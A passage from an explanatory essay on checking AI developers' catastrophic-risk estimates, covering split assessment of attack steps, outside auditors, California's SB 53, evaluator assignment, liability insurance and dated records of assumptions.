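Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack. For a biological weapon, one assessor could estimate the chance that a terrorist obtains the organism and another the chance that the terrorist releases it successfully. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the total to fit the limit. But each assessor needs to know what kind of attacker is likely to have completed the earlier steps, or the estimates won't reflect the connections between steps.

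Outside auditors would provide a stronger check. METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report because it could examine the evidence behind the rating. The California Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier version of the state's bill, describes a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030. The final law requires developers only to describe their approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how much they involved them. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that lowered four debatable inputs by a fifth could probably claim that exemption.

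Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge a developer's risk model using their own information. An organisation that had helped build the model should not audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest studying whether to assign evaluators at random, so that a developer can't pick a lenient one.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates the risk can lose its own money. The insurer therefore has good reason to check the developer's figures, but only for losses up to the policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion.

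Some details of a risk model could help criminals, so workshop participants favoured publishing general findings and giving the rest only to trusted bodies. They thought a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its exact numbers. Readers could use the structure to spot a missing scenario or a cause that several steps share. The structure would not help them detect the developer's change from 0.02 to 0.008 blackouts a year, which affected only the numbers.

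An auditor who saw only the final numbers might not detect it either, since each is plausible. But if the developer had to date its record of each assumption and keep the old entries, an auditor could see that all four inputs fell after the first total exceeded the limit.
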